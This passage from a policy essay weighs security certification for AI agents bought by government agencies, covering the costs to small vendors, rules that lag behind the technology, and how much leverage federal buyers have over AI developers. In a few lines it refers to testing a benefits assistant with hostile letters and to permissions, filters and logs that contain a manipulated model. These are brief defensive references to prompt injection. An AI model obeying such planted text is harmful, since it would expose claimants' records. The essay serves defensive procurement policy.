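The complaint is more convincing when applied to buyers. Certificate holders said that checking a supplier took an average of 58 fewer minutes if the supplier was also certified, out of the 264 they would otherwise have spent. That is a gain if the buyer uses the time to ask about things the certificate leaves out. The benefits agency, for example, could test the system with its own hostile letters. If the agency asks nothing further, the checklist has replaced security, as its critics fear.

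### Small vendors

Compliance hurts small firms more because many of its costs are fixed. A $50,000 assessment is 10% of a $500,000 contract but 0.1% of a $50 million one. Small suppliers to the Pentagon have objected strongly to outside certification.

In August 2026, small technology firms raised a more specific objection to GSA's June draft, which counted any modification that "could affect" security as a "material change" (ACT, *Public Comments of the Association for Competitive Technology*, 2026). Modern software may change hundreds of times a day, often automatically, and any change could in theory affect security. A large vendor could assign a team to report them all, but a six-person firm could not, and the benefits agency would not read the reports.

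That is a good reason to define the duty better. A vendor could report changes to the model, its tools, its permissions and its filters, but not a corrected spelling on a menu. ACT also suggested linking the clause to the amount and sensitivity of the data, and PSC asked for a phased timetable. Both would cut costs for small vendors without weakening the protection of medical records, provided the timetable delayed the paperwork and not the controls.

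Cyber Essentials suggests that a cheap baseline need not exclude small firms. Firms with fewer than 50 staff hold 69% of the basic certificates. They make up an even larger share of British businesses, so they certify at a much lower rate than big companies, but many never bid for government work. This does not show that small firms could afford a full outside assessment, which costs far more than the few hundred pounds charged for a basic certificate.

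Shared public testing of popular models would also help, because a small firm building on one of them would only have to show that its own permissions and filters work. Some vendors will still be unable to meet the requirements for sensitive data. Excluding them reduces competition, but an agency should not give a million claimants' files to a company that cannot afford to protect them.

### Rules that lag behind the technology

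The British evidence gives some reason to think that basic controls stay useful as new flaws appear. The government launched Cyber Essentials in 2014. Some of the breaches that Badva and colleagues reconstructed exploited flaws that became public only in 2021, but old rules about updates, accounts and settings still helped against them. The scheme's operators also review the controls every year.

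In an AI baseline, rules about permissions should age well, while tests of the model will need frequent updates. The government can write the permission rules into a contract clause and have a technical body maintain the tests, with the contract requiring the current version.

An agency that waits for NIST to finish its AI overlays before setting its own baseline will probably buy its first AI agents without any baseline. While NIST has been working on the overlays, vendors have moved from selling chatbots to selling agents that act on their own.

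### Is the government a big enough customer?

The $3.3 billion in federal AI awards for 2022 is out of date, and later totals are hard to compare because agencies increasingly get AI inside software they already buy. Individual government deals are small relative to a leading developer's revenue. OpenAI said its annualised revenue passed $20 billion in 2025, the year the Pentagon gave it a contract worth up to $200 million. Even if the Pentagon had spent the full amount in one year, it would have been about 1% of that revenue.

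Anthropic was willing to lose a Pentagon agreement of the same size rather than drop its last two restrictions on use. The government could not change those terms by threatening exclusion, so it should not assume that it can dictate how a developer trains its next model.

Security controls are an easier request, however. Anthropic was defending a principle, but few companies object on principle to access logs, which banks and hospitals also want. When several large customers want the same control, a vendor can build it once and sell it to all of them. Private buyers may also copy the government. Such and colleagues report that Hewlett-Packard required Cyber Essentials from all of its roughly 600 smaller suppliers in the UK, and Schoemaker describes NIST's cybersecurity framework as a de facto standard around the world.

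The developers charge federal agencies low prices, which suggests that they value government customers for more than immediate revenue. An agency's approval reassures other cautious buyers, and staff who use an assistant at work may come to prefer it. This gives the government some influence beyond what its spending provides, though that influence will shrink if the developers decide they no longer need the endorsement.

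The government's influence also varies along the supply chain. It is weakest over the company that trains the model and much stronger over the small firm that turns the model into a benefits assistant, because one federal contract may provide most of that firm's income for the year. The small firm usually controls the assistant's permissions, email tool and logs. Vendors that need the government's business therefore largely control the safeguards that do most to contain a manipulated model.
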